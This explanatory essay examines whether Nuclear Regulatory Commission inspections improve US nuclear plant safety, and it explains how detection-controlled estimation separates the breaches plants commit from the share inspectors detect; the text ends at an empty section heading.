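# Do NRC inspections make nuclear plants safer? The quantitative evidence

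## What NRC inspectors do and why their results are hard to read

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and oversees commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. The company that runs a plant, called the licensee, is responsible for running it safely. The NRC sets the requirements, sends inspectors to check whether the plant meets them, and can order a reactor to shut down if its safety is unacceptable. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) counted 94 operating power reactors.

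Measuring whether inspections make the plants safer is hard because most of the available numbers come from the inspections themselves. The number of violations found depends on how many the plant commits and how many somebody notices.

### Inspectors, findings and indicators

Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work full time at a plant. The agency has stationed them at plants since 1977, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2020). They live nearby, have an office on site, and visit on nights, weekends and holidays as needed. Each site now has at least two. They tour the plant, check that safety equipment is lined up and working, follow tests and maintenance, watch the operators in the control room, and respond first when something goes wrong. Specialists from the NRC's four regional offices inspect narrower subjects such as fire protection, radiation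 protection, security and emergency planning.

Most of this work belongs to the baseline programme, which every plant receives regardless of its record. Inspectors follow a set of procedures at fixed intervals, each of which requires a minimum number of samples, such as fire areas or equipment tests. They choose the samples based on risk. At a typical two-reactor site, the baseline took about 2,012 hours a year until recently. NRC staff proposed reducing this to 1,245 hours in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The five-member Commission that heads the agency approved the plan with amendments in March, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

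In addition to baseline inspections, the NRC conducts supplemental inspections at plants with poor results and special inspections after particular events or safety issues.

When an inspector notices something wrong, the NRC first asks whether it is a "performance deficiency". Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's note to the industry, defines this as a failure to meet a requirement or standard, where the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding, which the NRC grades in rising order of safety significance as green (very low), white, yellow or red. A plant that falls short of a standard that is not a legal requirement may receive a finding without a violation. Some violations are too minor to count as findings, though the plant must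 still correct them.

Nearly all findings are green, so a count of findings is almost entirely a count of small problems. In *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005, about 97% of them green. One green finding concerned a worker who did not wear the proper radiation detector. Only 12 findings were yellow or red. One of the red findings followed the failure of a steam generator tube, which raised the risk of a radioactive release.

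The NRC can also impose sanctions, including fines, which American law calls civil penalties. A researcher studying deterrence has to account for them as well as for the inspections. A bad grade also burdens an operator with more inspectors.

The other source of information is the licensees, which send the NRC performance indicators every three months, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns and the reliability of the sirens that warn people living nearby. Inspectors check the figures, but the licensees compile them and have an interest in making them look good. GAO found that 156 of more than 30,000 reported readings were outside the acceptable range.

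The NRC combines findings and indicators in its action matrix, a table with five columns running from good performance to unacceptable. On 1 July 2025, the NRC listed 92 reactors in the best column and two in the next. That is reassuring if the grades are right, but it leaves researchers very little variation to analyze.

### How much of a plant inspectors see

In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, published a much-simplified measure of coverage. The group wrote that "years ago" the NRC had asked its senior managers what share of a plant's activities (such as tests, maintenance tasks and changes in reactor power) its inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate in a year, and the managers answered 5%. This is a second-hand, undated account of an estimate, and the NRC has since changed the inspection programme it describes, so the figure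 is useful as history but not as a current measurement.

The group then used that figure to estimate how many problems inspectors had not found in 2011, when they recorded 846 green findings. If inspectors looked at one task in 20, and problems were equally common in the other 19, there would be 16,074 more green findings in the work the NRC did not examine.

That figure is right only if unexamined work is as faulty as examined work, and its faults matter as much. The same article casts doubt on this by noting that inspectors watch far more maintenance on emergency diesel generators than changing of light bulbs. The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice every fault in the work they examine, an error that biases the figure in the opposite direction. The plant-wide detection rate depends on both the share of work inspectors examine and the share of breaches they notice in that work,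 so even a good 5% coverage figure would not be enough to calculate it.

The article's better point is that a fault found by an NRC inspector has already got past every barrier that NRC rules require: trained workers, written procedures, review by supervisors, testing, and the plant's own audits. Fixing one badly maintained valve does little if the procedure that caused the fault stays in place, because the plant will maintain the valve the same way next year. Correcting the procedure could prevent many faults that no inspector would ever have seen. This is one plausible way that inspecting a small sample could improve a whole plant.

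### Three questions that run together

Arguments about inspection tend to treat three questions as one: whether inspections find violations, whether finding violations reduces later ones, and whether having fewer violations lowers the risk of an accident.

NRC inspectors do find breaches, at least sometimes. An NRC staff member told Nilsen (2026), in the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The staff member described some of the catches as significant for safety, but added that no one catches everything. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the standard example of a missed problem. In March 2002, extensive corrosion came to light there, including a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the NRC had to ask itself how its oversight had missed it. Nobody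 can tell from the record what proportion of breaches inspectors catch.

Whether finding violations reduces later ones depends on how the operator responds. It may correct the underlying cause, as the Union of Concerned Scientists wants. It may also take more care everywhere because it expects inspections, a deterrent effect that can work even when no violations have been recorded. But it could instead fix only the fault that was found, or focus its care on what inspectors are known to check. A list of findings looks much the same in all these cases.

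Fewer breaches should mean less accident risk, other things being equal, but how much less depends on which breaches go away. A plant might eliminate hundreds of green-level breaches and barely change its chance of damaging the reactor core, while one patch of unnoticed corrosion in the wrong place could add more risk than all of them combined.

### What to count when accidents are so rare

Accidents are too rare to test the effect of inspections directly by comparing accident rates under strong and weak inspection. The worst accident at a US commercial plant happened in 1979, when equipment failures and a poor emergency response led to a partial meltdown of one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

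We can learn little about the effect of inspections from the accident record. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a severe accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years under weak inspection and half as often under strong inspection. Ninety-four reactors running for 25 years make 2,350 reactor-years, so the chance of no severe accident in that time is about 79% under weak inspection and 89% under strong inspection. A clean record is likely either way, so it is hardly evidence for either, even though strong inspection halves the risk in this example.

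Researchers therefore count something more common that they hope moves with accident risk. The NRC counts accident precursors. Its analysts take an event, such as a loss of outside power, or a period when safety equipment was out of action, and use a model of the plant to calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage. If the probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million, the event or period counts as a precursor. If it is at least one in a thousand, the precursor is classed as "significant". The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, or roughly one for every 13 reactor-years. That is enough to follow a national trend but too few to compare individual plants. The count also depends on the risk model, and it omits degraded equipment that nobody noticed, because the analysts draw their candidates from plants' event reports and from inspection reports.

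Automatic shutdowns, or scrams, avoid much of that difficulty. In a scram, the protection system suddenly stops the reactor. This interrupts the flow of electricity, so a plant can hardly hide it, and NRC staff describe the data as "objective and generally not subject to interpretation". Scrams are also more frequent than precursors. But they are an ambiguous measure of safety, because a scram is a sign both that something upset the plant and that the protection system worked. Most scrams lead to nothing worse than lost output.

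Other substitutes for accident risk include unplanned outages, scores in emergency exercises, the plants' self-reported indicators, and "abnormal occurrences", a label for events reported as significant for safety whose definition varies across the literature. Each involves a trade-off between how closely it tracks accident risk and either how many cases it provides or how hard the record is to overlook or distort.

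### A safer plant with more violations on record

A less ambitious study could test whether inspection reduces noncompliance, meaning all breaches of NRC requirements, detected or not. The number of violations found is the obvious measure, but it can mislead, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a plant commits 100 breaches in a year, and inspectors detect 20% of them. The NRC then increases its inspection effort, so the detection rate doubles to 40% and the operator takes more care, committing only 75 breaches.

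| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches committed | 100 | 75 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 40% |
| Violations found | 20 | 30 |
| Breaches nobody notices | 80 | 45 |

Suppose a plant's breaches fall from 100 to 75 while the share that inspectors find rises from 20% to 40%. Violations found then rise from 20 to 30, so the plant appears to be getting worse on the public record even though noncompliance has fallen by a quarter. At the higher detection rate, breaches would have to fall to 50 for violations found to stay at 20. Inspection could therefore cut breaches by nearly half and still appear to increase them.

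The example also works in reverse. If the NRC cuts inspection effort, the detection rate might fall from 40% to 20%, and the operator might become less careful and commit 100 breaches instead of 75. Inspectors would then find 20 violations instead of 30, and the drop could be presented as improved performance.

The underlying relation is just multiplication:

$$\text{violations found} = \text{breaches committed} \times \text{detection rate}$$

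The number of violations found is known, but the number of breaches and the detection rate are not. Thirty violations could come from 75 breaches at a detection rate of 40%, or from 150 breaches at 20%. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish between the two possibilities. Distinguishing between them requires other information, such as who did the inspecting or an outcome that can be observed without an inspector. Detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that models how breaches are committed and how they are detected as two linked processes, is an attempt to supply that information.

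### Troubled plants attract inspectors

Suppose that detection were perfect and researchers could see every breach. They would still have trouble with reverse causation.

Suppose a well-run plant commits 20 breaches a year and gets 1,250 hours of inspection. A badly run plant commits 100, so the NRC sends extra inspectors, bringing its total to 2,000 hours. The extra inspection cuts its breaches by a fifth, to 80. A researcher who compares the two plants would still see four times as many breaches at the one with 750 more hours of inspection, and could wrongly conclude that inspection is useless or even harmful.

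NRC policy calls for more inspection of plants that show problems. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since 1 July, supplemental inspections generally follow white, yellow or red findings, or indicators that cross a threshold. GAO found that 79 of the 103 plants then operating spent some time under increased oversight between 2001 and 2005. Since baseline inspection is about the same at every plant, a good part of the difference in inspection hours between plants comes from the extra inspections of those in trouble.

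Following one plant over time is better, but it can mislead in the opposite direction, making inspections look more effective than they are. The NRC sends extra inspectors when a plant's results are at their worst, and some plants would have recovered anyway, for instance because a run of bad luck ended. Researchers would like inspection effort to vary for reasons unrelated to a plant's condition, but the NRC has no reason to assign it that way.

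Policy arguments run into the same problem. During Donald Trump's first presidency, NRC staff recommended fewer inspections, arguing in part that plants were performing well. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, in Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*, that this ignored "the cause-and-effect relationship between inspections and good performances". This was a real gap in the staff's argument, but pointing it out does not establish that inspections caused the good performance. In 2026 the NRC staff again cited better performance as a reason to inspect less. By their figures, baseline inspection hours had fallen only about 7% between 2000 and the current programme. Because plants improved over those 25 years under nearly constant baseline inspection, the record provides very little evidence about how they will perform with 38% less.

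## How detection-controlled estimation separates violations from detection

Detection-controlled estimation tries to separate the number of breaches from the detection rate by giving each its own equation. One equation describes what leads a plant to commit breaches, such as its age or its operator. The other describes what leads an inspector to notice them, such as who the inspector is and how long the visit lasts. A researcher fits both equations together to the recorded violations. This may work because some factors belong in only one equation. For example, sending a more observant inspector changes how many breaches are noticed on that visit, but not how many were already there.

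Jonathan Feinstein, an economist, developed the method in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Detection controlled estimation* (1987). He applied it to more than a thousand NRC inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) and published a general treatment, with theorems about when it works, in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). Researchers later used the method to study taxes, where they have some outside checks on its results that are not available for nuclear inspections.

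### One inspection, one yes or no

In the simplest version, an inspection either records a violation or does not. For inspection $i$, let $x_i$ be a list of numbers describing the plant and $z_i$ a list describing the inspection. The researcher wants to estimate two sets of weights, $b$ and $c$, which say how much each item on the lists matters. $F$ and $G$ are curves that turn the weighted totals into probabilities:

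$$P(\text{breach}) = F(x_i'b), \qquad P(\text{detected, if present}) = G(z_i'c)$$

A common choice for both is the logistic curve, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which climbs in an S shape from 0 to 1.

An inspector records a violation only if the plant is in breach, which has probability $F$, and the inspector notices the breach, which has probability $G$. The probability of a recorded violation is therefore $FG$. The inspector records nothing if the plant is clean, with probability $1-F$, or if it is in breach and the inspector misses it, with probability $F(1-G)$. These add up to $1-FG$. If half of all plants are in breach and inspectors notice 40% of breaches, then inspectors record a violation in 20 of every 100 inspections and nothing in the other 80. Of those 80, 50 are clean plants and 30 are missed breaches, so more than a third of the plants that look clean are in breach.

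The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole record of results. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, and choose the $b$ and $c$ that make it as large as possible:

$$\log L(b,c)=\sum_{\text{found}}\log\left[F(x_i'b)\,G(z_i'c)\right]+\sum_{\text{not found}}\log\left[1-F(x_i'b)\,G(z_i'c)\right]$$

$F$ and $G$ never appear apart in this formula. Nearly everything that is difficult about the method comes from that.

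The formula also assumes that, once the researcher has accounted for $x$ and $z$, the chance events that produce a breach are independent of those that reveal it. This would fail if, say, a plant's records were hardest to follow in the weeks when its work was sloppiest. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) relaxed this assumption by letting the two kinds of event be correlated.

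The other assumption is that inspectors never record a violation that did not happen. In the model, an inspector who does so looks like one who misses very little. Tax audits give some idea of how large this problem could be. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* reports that only 63% of the extra tax American examiners recommended in operational audits from 2015 to 2019 survived appeals and abatements. Some of the rest may have been real evasion that examiners could not prove, and these were not the research audits to which economists fit the model. Still, the figure suggests that the examiners who recommend the most extra tax do not necessarily detect the most evasion.

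### From yes or no to counts

Inspections often turn up several violations, so a count model is usually more natural. Let the number of breaches present at a visit follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for events that happen independently at some average rate, here $\lambda$. The inspector notices each one independently with probability $G$. To find exactly $k$ violations there must be $k$ or more breaches, of which the inspector notices $k$:

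$$P(k)=\sum_{n\ge k}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n}}{n!}\binom{n}{k}G^{k}(1-G)^{n-k}$$

Writing $m=n-k$ for the number missed, this becomes

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}(\lambda G)^{k}}{k!}\sum_{m\ge 0}\frac{[\lambda(1-G)]^{m}}{m!}=\frac{e^{-\lambda G}(\lambda G)^{k}}{k!}$$

because the sum equals $e^{\lambda(1-G)}$. Violations found therefore follow a Poisson distribution too, with mean $\lambda G$, the true rate times the detection rate. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the weights, the log-likelihood is

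$$\log L=\sum_i\left[k_i\log(\lambda_i G_i)-\lambda_i G_i\right]$$

The spread of the counts adds no information beyond their average. An average of ten violations per visit at a 30% detection rate and an average of five at 60% both lead to three violations found on average, with the same 5% chance of finding none and the same chance of finding every other number.

Real counts tend to be more scattered than a Poisson distribution allows. In *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a statistics thesis on the method, Cohen (2007) applied it to 1,963 planned inspections of American paper-industry workplaces. These inspections found an average of 2.75 serious violations each, with a variance of about 15, whereas a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. The usual fix is to let the true rate vary at random from visit to visit, which produces a negative binomial distribution with an extra parameter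 for the scatter. Its mean is still $\lambda G$, and the extra parameter does not help separate $\lambda$ from $G$.

### Two inspectors at two plants

It is easier to see what the method can and cannot recover in a small case. The numbers are invented. Inspectors A and B each visit two plants many times, and these are the average numbers of violations they find per visit:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
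|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 6 | 3 |
| Inspector B | 4 | 2 |

Inspector A finds 1.5 times as many breaches as inspector B at both plants, and both inspectors find twice as many at plant 1 as at plant 2. If the two inspectors saw the plants in the same condition, then A is 1.5 times as likely as B to notice a breach, and plant 1 commits breaches at twice the rate of plant 2. We can work out both ratios without knowing the true number of breaches.

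But the averages are compatible with many different levels:

| Breaches per visit, plants 1 and 2 | Detection rates, A and B | Missed by A at plant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 100% and 67% | 0 |
| 7.5 and 3.75 | 80% and 53% | 1.5 |
| 10 and 5 | 60% and 40% | 4 |
| 20 and 10 | 30% and 20% | 14 |

Every row reproduces the four averages exactly. Doubling all the breach rates and halving all the detection rates leaves the record unchanged, so more visits would not help tell the rows apart. Plant 1 must commit at least six breaches, because A cannot notice more than 100% of them, but there is no upper limit.

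The four averages can be used to check the assumption that breach rates and detection rates multiply. If B had found 4 at plant 1 but only 1 at plant 2, no two breach rates and two detection rates could have fitted the averages, and the researcher would have learned that B is relatively worse at plant 2. Passing this check does not establish how high the breach or detection rates actually are.

Relative rates are enough to rank plants or decide which inspectors need training, but a researcher needs absolute rates to estimate how many breaches the NRC misses. Feinstein made the same distinction in his tax study, warning that absolute detection rates are harder to estimate than relative ones.

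### Fixing the level with an assumed curve

One way to separate violations from detection is to assume a shape for the detection curve. Suppose inspectors make short, medium and long visits to one plant, with visit length increasing in equal steps. They find an average of 2, 5 and 8 violations, respectively, and the length of the visit affects only detection.

With a logistic curve, each equal step in hours multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor. If the plant has 10 breaches per visit, the detection rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, and the odds are 1 to 4, 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so each step multiplies them by four. If the plant has 16 breaches, the detection rates are 12.5%, 31% and 50%, and the odds grow by a factor of 3.2 and then 2.2, so no logistic curve fits. Ten is the only number of breaches that makes the two factors equal.

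So the researcher has recovered the true level from nothing but violations found, which looks like a conjuring trick. The level came out of the shape of the curve, and a different shape gives a different level:

| Assumed detection curve | Breaches per visit | Detection rates: short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10 | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| Gompertz (slow to approach 100%) | 13.1 | 15%, 38%, 61% |
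| Gompertz reversed (quick to approach 100%) | 8.4 | 24%, 59%, 95% |
| Straight line | anything from 8 up | depends on the level |

All four fit the three averages perfectly. One S-shaped curve implies that the inspector misses about 3.4 breaches on a medium visit, while another implies 8.1. The normal curve, the other usual choice in applied work, also gives 10 here because it is symmetrical like the logistic. A researcher who got the same answer from both might feel reassured without good reason.

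More variation in the length of visits would help to choose between the curves. At a fourth length, one step longer, the logistic curve predicts 9.4 violations found, the Gompertz 10.2 and the reversed Gompertz 8.4. With Poisson counts, the average from 100 visits of that length would have a standard error of about 0.3, small enough to choose between these three. If visits were long enough for detection to approach 100%, the number found would approach the number present, and the shape of the curve would stop mattering. Cohen notes that data extending that far would make identification much easier but are difficult to obtain in practice.

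### Fixing the level with outside information

The alternative is to learn one inspector's detection rate some other way and calculate the rest from it. If the NRC knew that inspector A notices 90% of breaches, it could work out that plant 1 has 6.7 breaches per visit, plant 2 has 3.3, and inspector B notices 60% of them.

For tax examiners, Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to an outstanding group and calibrating the others against that group. (Planted faults or a second independent inspection could serve the same purpose.) Without such a test, he explained, one can think of the method as picking out the "best" examiners in the data, assigning them the highest detection rates, and grading everyone else by comparison. The rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. That range makes a large difference to the estimate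 of missed violations. In the two-plant example, A misses two breaches on each visit to plant 1 if A's rate is 75%, but only two-thirds of a breach if it is 90%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still uses the method and acknowledges this weakness. *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) explains that the estimates infer how much income top examiners would have found if they had done all the audits. The IRS thinks this works reasonably well for most kinds of income, but doubts that it can fully account for offshore accounts, digital assets and complicated partnerships, which even top examiners struggle to detect.

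The same limit applies to nuclear plants. If every inspector misses some type of violation, comparing inspectors cannot reveal it, because it appears in none of their counts. Corrosion like that at Davis-Besse would not have appeared in data on violations found if it had stayed hidden.

If the regulator can afford it, having all examiners check a sample thoroughly is better than searching for the best examiners. In *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data*, a conference talk on a new IRS research programme, Feinstein (2004) described a calibration sample of about 1,100 taxpayers who would all get full audits. In the main sample, the IRS accepted some returns without contacting the taxpayer and checked only a few items on others. Comparing the two samples would show how much the lighter treatment missed, but not how much the full audits missed. Feinstein worried that there might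 be too few cases per examiner to estimate what the full audits missed.

### Who gets sent where

The two-plant example works because both inspectors visit both plants. If A inspected only plant 1 and B only plant 2, the record would show 6 violations found by A and 2 by B. A might be three times as likely to detect a violation, or plant 1 might have three times as many violations, and we couldn't tell which from the record. This problem is greater with data from resident inspectors, who spend years at one site, than with data from regional specialists, whose work can take them to several plants.

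Even with overlap, the estimates can be wrong if the NRC assigns inspectors according to a condition that the researcher cannot see. Suppose A and B each notice half of all breaches, and a plant has 8 breaches on an ordinary visit and 12 during a bad period. If managers send B on the ordinary visits and A when they are worried, B finds 4 and A finds 6. The model would estimate A's detection rate as 1.5 times B's and would miss the bad periods entirely.

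The choice of inspector must therefore be unrelated to the number of breaches among plants with the same $x$. Managers can send their best inspectors to old or large plants if the model includes age and size, but they can't assign inspectors on a hunch that the researcher has no record of. Random assignment would guarantee that the condition holds. Without it, baseline inspections are safer to use than supplemental ones. Cohen made a similar choice with the workplace data, keeping planned inspections and dropping those that followed accidents or complaints.

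### Breaches that stay until somebody finds them

The models described so far treat each inspection separately. But a missing fire seal or an out-of-date procedure may persist for years, so inspectors will often encounter violations that earlier inspections missed. Feinstein extended his 1989 models to allow for this, which changes how a count of violations should be interpreted.

Let a plant commit $n$ new breaches between visits, and let every breach last until an inspector notices it, after which the plant fixes it. If $U$ breaches are left over after one visit, then $U+n$ are present at the next, and a share $1-g$ of those escape again, where $g$ is the detection rate. In a steady state the leftover number stays the same:

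$$U=(1-g)(U+n)\quad\Rightarrow\quad U=\frac{n(1-g)}{g}$$

The number found at each visit is $g(U+n)$, which equals $n$. With four new breaches per period, inspectors find four per visit at any constant detection rate above zero. At a plant with a 50% detection rate, they find four out of eight and leave four behind. At a plant with a 25% rate, they find four out of sixteen and leave twelve, three times the backlog of the first plant.

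Detection does show up in the counts when it changes. If the rate improves from 25% to 50%, the new inspectors work through the backlog:

| | Breaches present | Found | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| First visit after | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Eventually | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The number of violations found doubles and then drifts back to where it started. Someone reading the counts would probably conclude that the plant had got worse and then recovered, when it had been committing four violations per period all along. Worse detection has the opposite effect. If the detection rate falls from 50% to 25%, inspectors find 2 violations in the first period, then 2.5, then 2.9, and the count gradually returns towards 4 while the backlog of undetected violations grows from 4 to 12. If the cut in baseline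 inspection that the Commission approved in 2026 lowers detection, that could explain part of any early fall in findings.

The surge also provides information about the level of the detection rate, which the basic model lacks. The excess over four falls from 4 to 2 to 1 because inspectors miss half of the extra backlog at each visit. In general, the excess is multiplied by $1-g$ each time, so a researcher could calculate the new detection rate, $g$, from how fast the excess shrinks.

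This depends on breaches lasting until an inspector finds them. If the plant fixed half of the missed breaches between visits, the excess would shrink to a quarter of its size from one visit to the next, and the researcher would wrongly infer a detection rate of 75% instead of 50%. A mixture of obvious and obscure breaches would also make the estimate too high, because inspectors would find the obvious ones first and the excess would shrink too quickly. Researchers can investigate this assumption, unlike the choice of a curve, for example by looking at how old breaches are when someone finds them.

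### When the equations have one answer

Cohen works out when the model is identified, meaning that only one set of weights fits. Cohen assumes that the researcher knows the exact expected number of violations found for every combination of plant and inspection.

The method fails in some of his cases because different equations give the same product. If both equations are exponential, adding any amount to the constant in the first and subtracting it from the constant in the second leaves their product unchanged, as doubling and halving did in the two-inspector example. If both are straight lines, multiplying the first by a constant and dividing the second by it has the same effect. Even two logistic curves fail if the plant variable and the inspection variable each take only two values, because there are too few independent facts to determine the four weights.

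A less obvious failure occurs when the same variables appear in both equations. If a plant's age affects both how often it commits violations and how easily inspectors notice them, and both curves are logistic, swapping the curves leaves their product unchanged. A researcher might be able to tell from the data that one process rises with age and the other falls, but not whether violations or detection is the one that rises.

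Cohen's oddest case has infinitely many solutions with gaps between them. He builds it from an exponential curve with a small ripple, chosen so that multiplying certain weights by about 535 leaves the predictions unchanged. No one would use such a curve in practice, but he includes it as a counterexample to a theorem in Feinstein's 1990 paper. Under that theorem, if the variables meet certain conditions, identification can fail only when both curves are exponential. Cohen's example meets the conditions, and identification fails even though the curves are not both exponential. He thinks the theorem holds if each equation has a continuous variable that the other lacks, and if its conclusion is limited to identifying the weights "up to a constant and scalar multiple". The second change makes the theorem significantly weaker, because an unknown constant can leave the level undetermined.

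With the rippled curve, a common check for identification also fails. When a model is not identified, its likelihood often has a flat ridge, along which the weights can change without worsening the fit, and software can detect that ridge. Here each solution sits on a separate peak, so the likelihood looks normal around whichever one the software finds.

Cohen proves that two logistic curves are identified if a variable with three distinct values affects one process and not the other. The example above with three visit lengths worked for much the same reason. He also gives a more realistic example, in which breaches occur at an exponential rate and detection follows a normal curve. One variable affects both processes, another affects only breaches, and a third, with three values, affects only detection. He checks numerically that only one set of weights fits.

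His rules of thumb are that at least one equation should be suitably curved, such as a logistic or normal one, and that a variable with at least three values should matter in that equation and not appear in the other. No variable may be an exact combination of the rest. These conditions are much easier to meet than Feinstein's requirement of continuous variables, and regulators' records could plausibly meet them.

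It is harder to find a variable that really affects only detection. In the workplace data, the only variable that Cohen could assign to detection alone was how long the case stayed open. That included time for paperwork and appeals, and a case may well stay open longer because inspectors found many violations, which would reverse the causation. Without this variable, however, the model was not identified. Cohen tried to address the causation problem by treating duration as a sign of the inspector's suspicion, and estimated an average of about six serious violations per inspection and a detection rate of 51%. He acknowledges that some questions about causation remain, so the 51% deserves little weight.

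Even an identified model can have too little data to estimate an effect precisely. Only 17 of the planned inspections came with advance notice, and in one version of the model the estimated effect of notice on detection was 17, with a standard error of 2,097. Cohen dropped the notice variable from the detection equation.

### Are the assumptions arbitrary?

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, faced a similar problem with French plants and chose not to use Feinstein's approach. They object that his identification depends crucially on strong assumptions about the distribution of the unobserved factors, which are everything that affects breaches or detection but is missing from $x$ and $z$. They call these assumptions "rather arbitrary" because no economic theory guides them. Assuming a distribution amounts to choosing the shape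 of the curve, so this is a more general version of the problem with the three lengths of visit.

The criticism seems right for absolute detection rates. There may be theoretical grounds to expect that longer inspections find more violations, and perhaps that each extra hour adds less than the one before. But theory gives no reason to prefer a logistic curve to a Gompertz, and that choice changed the estimate from 10 violations to 13.

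This objection is much weaker against relative results. The finding that inspector A notices 1.5 times as many breaches as inspector B came from comparing them at the same plants, without using an S-shaped curve. The comparison is valid only if the multiplication holds and inspectors are assigned fairly. Those are substantial assumptions, but neither is about the distribution of unobserved factors.

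The data can also rule out some shapes. When Cohen replaced the number of days a case stayed open with its logarithm, so that the first day counted for more than the hundredth, the model fitted clearly better. The change also affected the estimated number of violations. For an unannounced full safety inspection at a non-union factory making goods such as bags and envelopes, his coefficients imply about 4.9 serious violations using the number of days and 6.1 using its logarithm.

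The best outside test of the method comes from tax evasion. Feinstein estimated that total evasion was 1.94 times what examiners detected in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, meaning that they detected about half. The IRS derived most of its own multipliers from a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked certain returns using records they did not have in the first round. For people who filed returns in 1982, Feinstein's method put the lost tax at $47.0 billion and the IRS method put it at $46.2 billion. Such close agreement between two very different methods is encouraging, but the 90% confidence interval for Feinstein's multiplier ran from roughly 1.6 to 2.4, and both methods could have missed evasion that left no records.

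When Feinstein modelled overstated deductions and unreported income separately in the same study, the estimated detection rate was somewhat lower for deductions. Tax officials generally believe that overstated deductions are easier to catch, because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein called the detection estimates "somewhat troubling" and took them as a reason for caution about absolute levels. He also assumed that examiners catch every overstated deduction and estimated detection only for unreported income. The 1982 multiplier barely changed, from 1.94 to 2.01, but the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77. A multiplier of 2.77 means that examiners in 1985 missed $1.77 for every dollar they found, instead of 96 cents.

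In *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999), Feinstein presents the method alongside two others, intensive checks on a small part of the population and comparisons between different datasets and models, and does not treat it as sufficient by itself. Bizet and colleagues instead studied automatic shutdowns, because observing them does not depend on anyone choosing to report them. They did not need to assume a detection curve for those events, but their measure leaves out every breach that does not shut down a reactor.

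## Feinstein's study of more than a thousand NRC inspections

The simplest way to use NRC inspection records is to add up the violations. The totals vary widely by type of inspection and by year, and the totals alone can't explain why. Feinstein tried to learn more by modelling individual inspections.

### Hours of inspection per breach

In the 1970s, the NRC organised its inspections into modules. Each module was a written procedure covering one subject, such as radiation protection or emergency planning. Lynch, Bradley and colleagues (1980), in *Allocation of NRC Inspection Effort to Risk-Related Activities in Nuclear Power Plants*, examined for the NRC whether inspectors were spending their hours on the right modules. One of their measures was the number of hours inspectors spent for each breach they found. For inspectors based in the regional offices, from 1976 to 1978, the figures were:

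| Stage of the plant's life | Inspection hours | Breaches found | Hours per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before operation | 24,297 | 65 | 374 |
| Start-up tests | 9,187 | 106 | 87 |
| Operation | 136,114 | 2,852 | 48 |

Only 17 of these 3,023 breaches were in the most serious of the three grades the NRC then used.

Inspectors found about eight times as many breaches per hour at operating plants as during the tests before operation. Operating plants may have more breaches, or their breaches may be easier to notice. Lynch and colleagues wrote that when an inspection finds few problems, either it cannot detect them or there are few to detect, and that the NRC should then revise the inspection or spend less time on it. The right choice depends on which explanation is true, because spending less time on an inspection that already misses problems would make detection worse.

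They also looked for differences between the modules with very high and very low rates. With few exceptions, inspectors had to do much the same kind of work in both.

At operating plants, inspectors found a breach for every 17 hours they spent on environmental protection, 24 on radiation protection and 48 on pipe supports. Lynch and colleagues suggested inspecting several of the high-yield subjects more often. They had too little information to rank subjects by their importance to safety, so they treated them all as equally important. Their advice is therefore good for finding as many breaches as possible, but the breaches that take less time to find could matter much less to safety than those that take longer.

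The advice may not even help inspectors find more breaches. Hours per breach is an average, and an extra hour of inspection may turn up fewer breaches than the average hour. If breaches last until an inspector notices them, extra visits do not raise the yearly count in the long run. Doubling a module's visits would then halve the number of breaches found per visit, making the module look half as productive even though it would do more good by leaving fewer breaches undetected at any time.

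Resident inspectors, whose programme was new, recorded 21 breaches in 3,458 hours, or one every 165 hours. Regional inspectors averaged one every 56 hours overall, almost three times as often. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a 95% interval for the residents' figure runs from about 110 to 270 hours, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Residents may have spent more of their time on work other than looking for breaches, or asked the plant to fix small faults without recording them. The plants may also have been more careful with an inspector on site. Lynch and colleagues thought the data on residents too thin to support significant conclusions.

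### Fewer violations from more inspection

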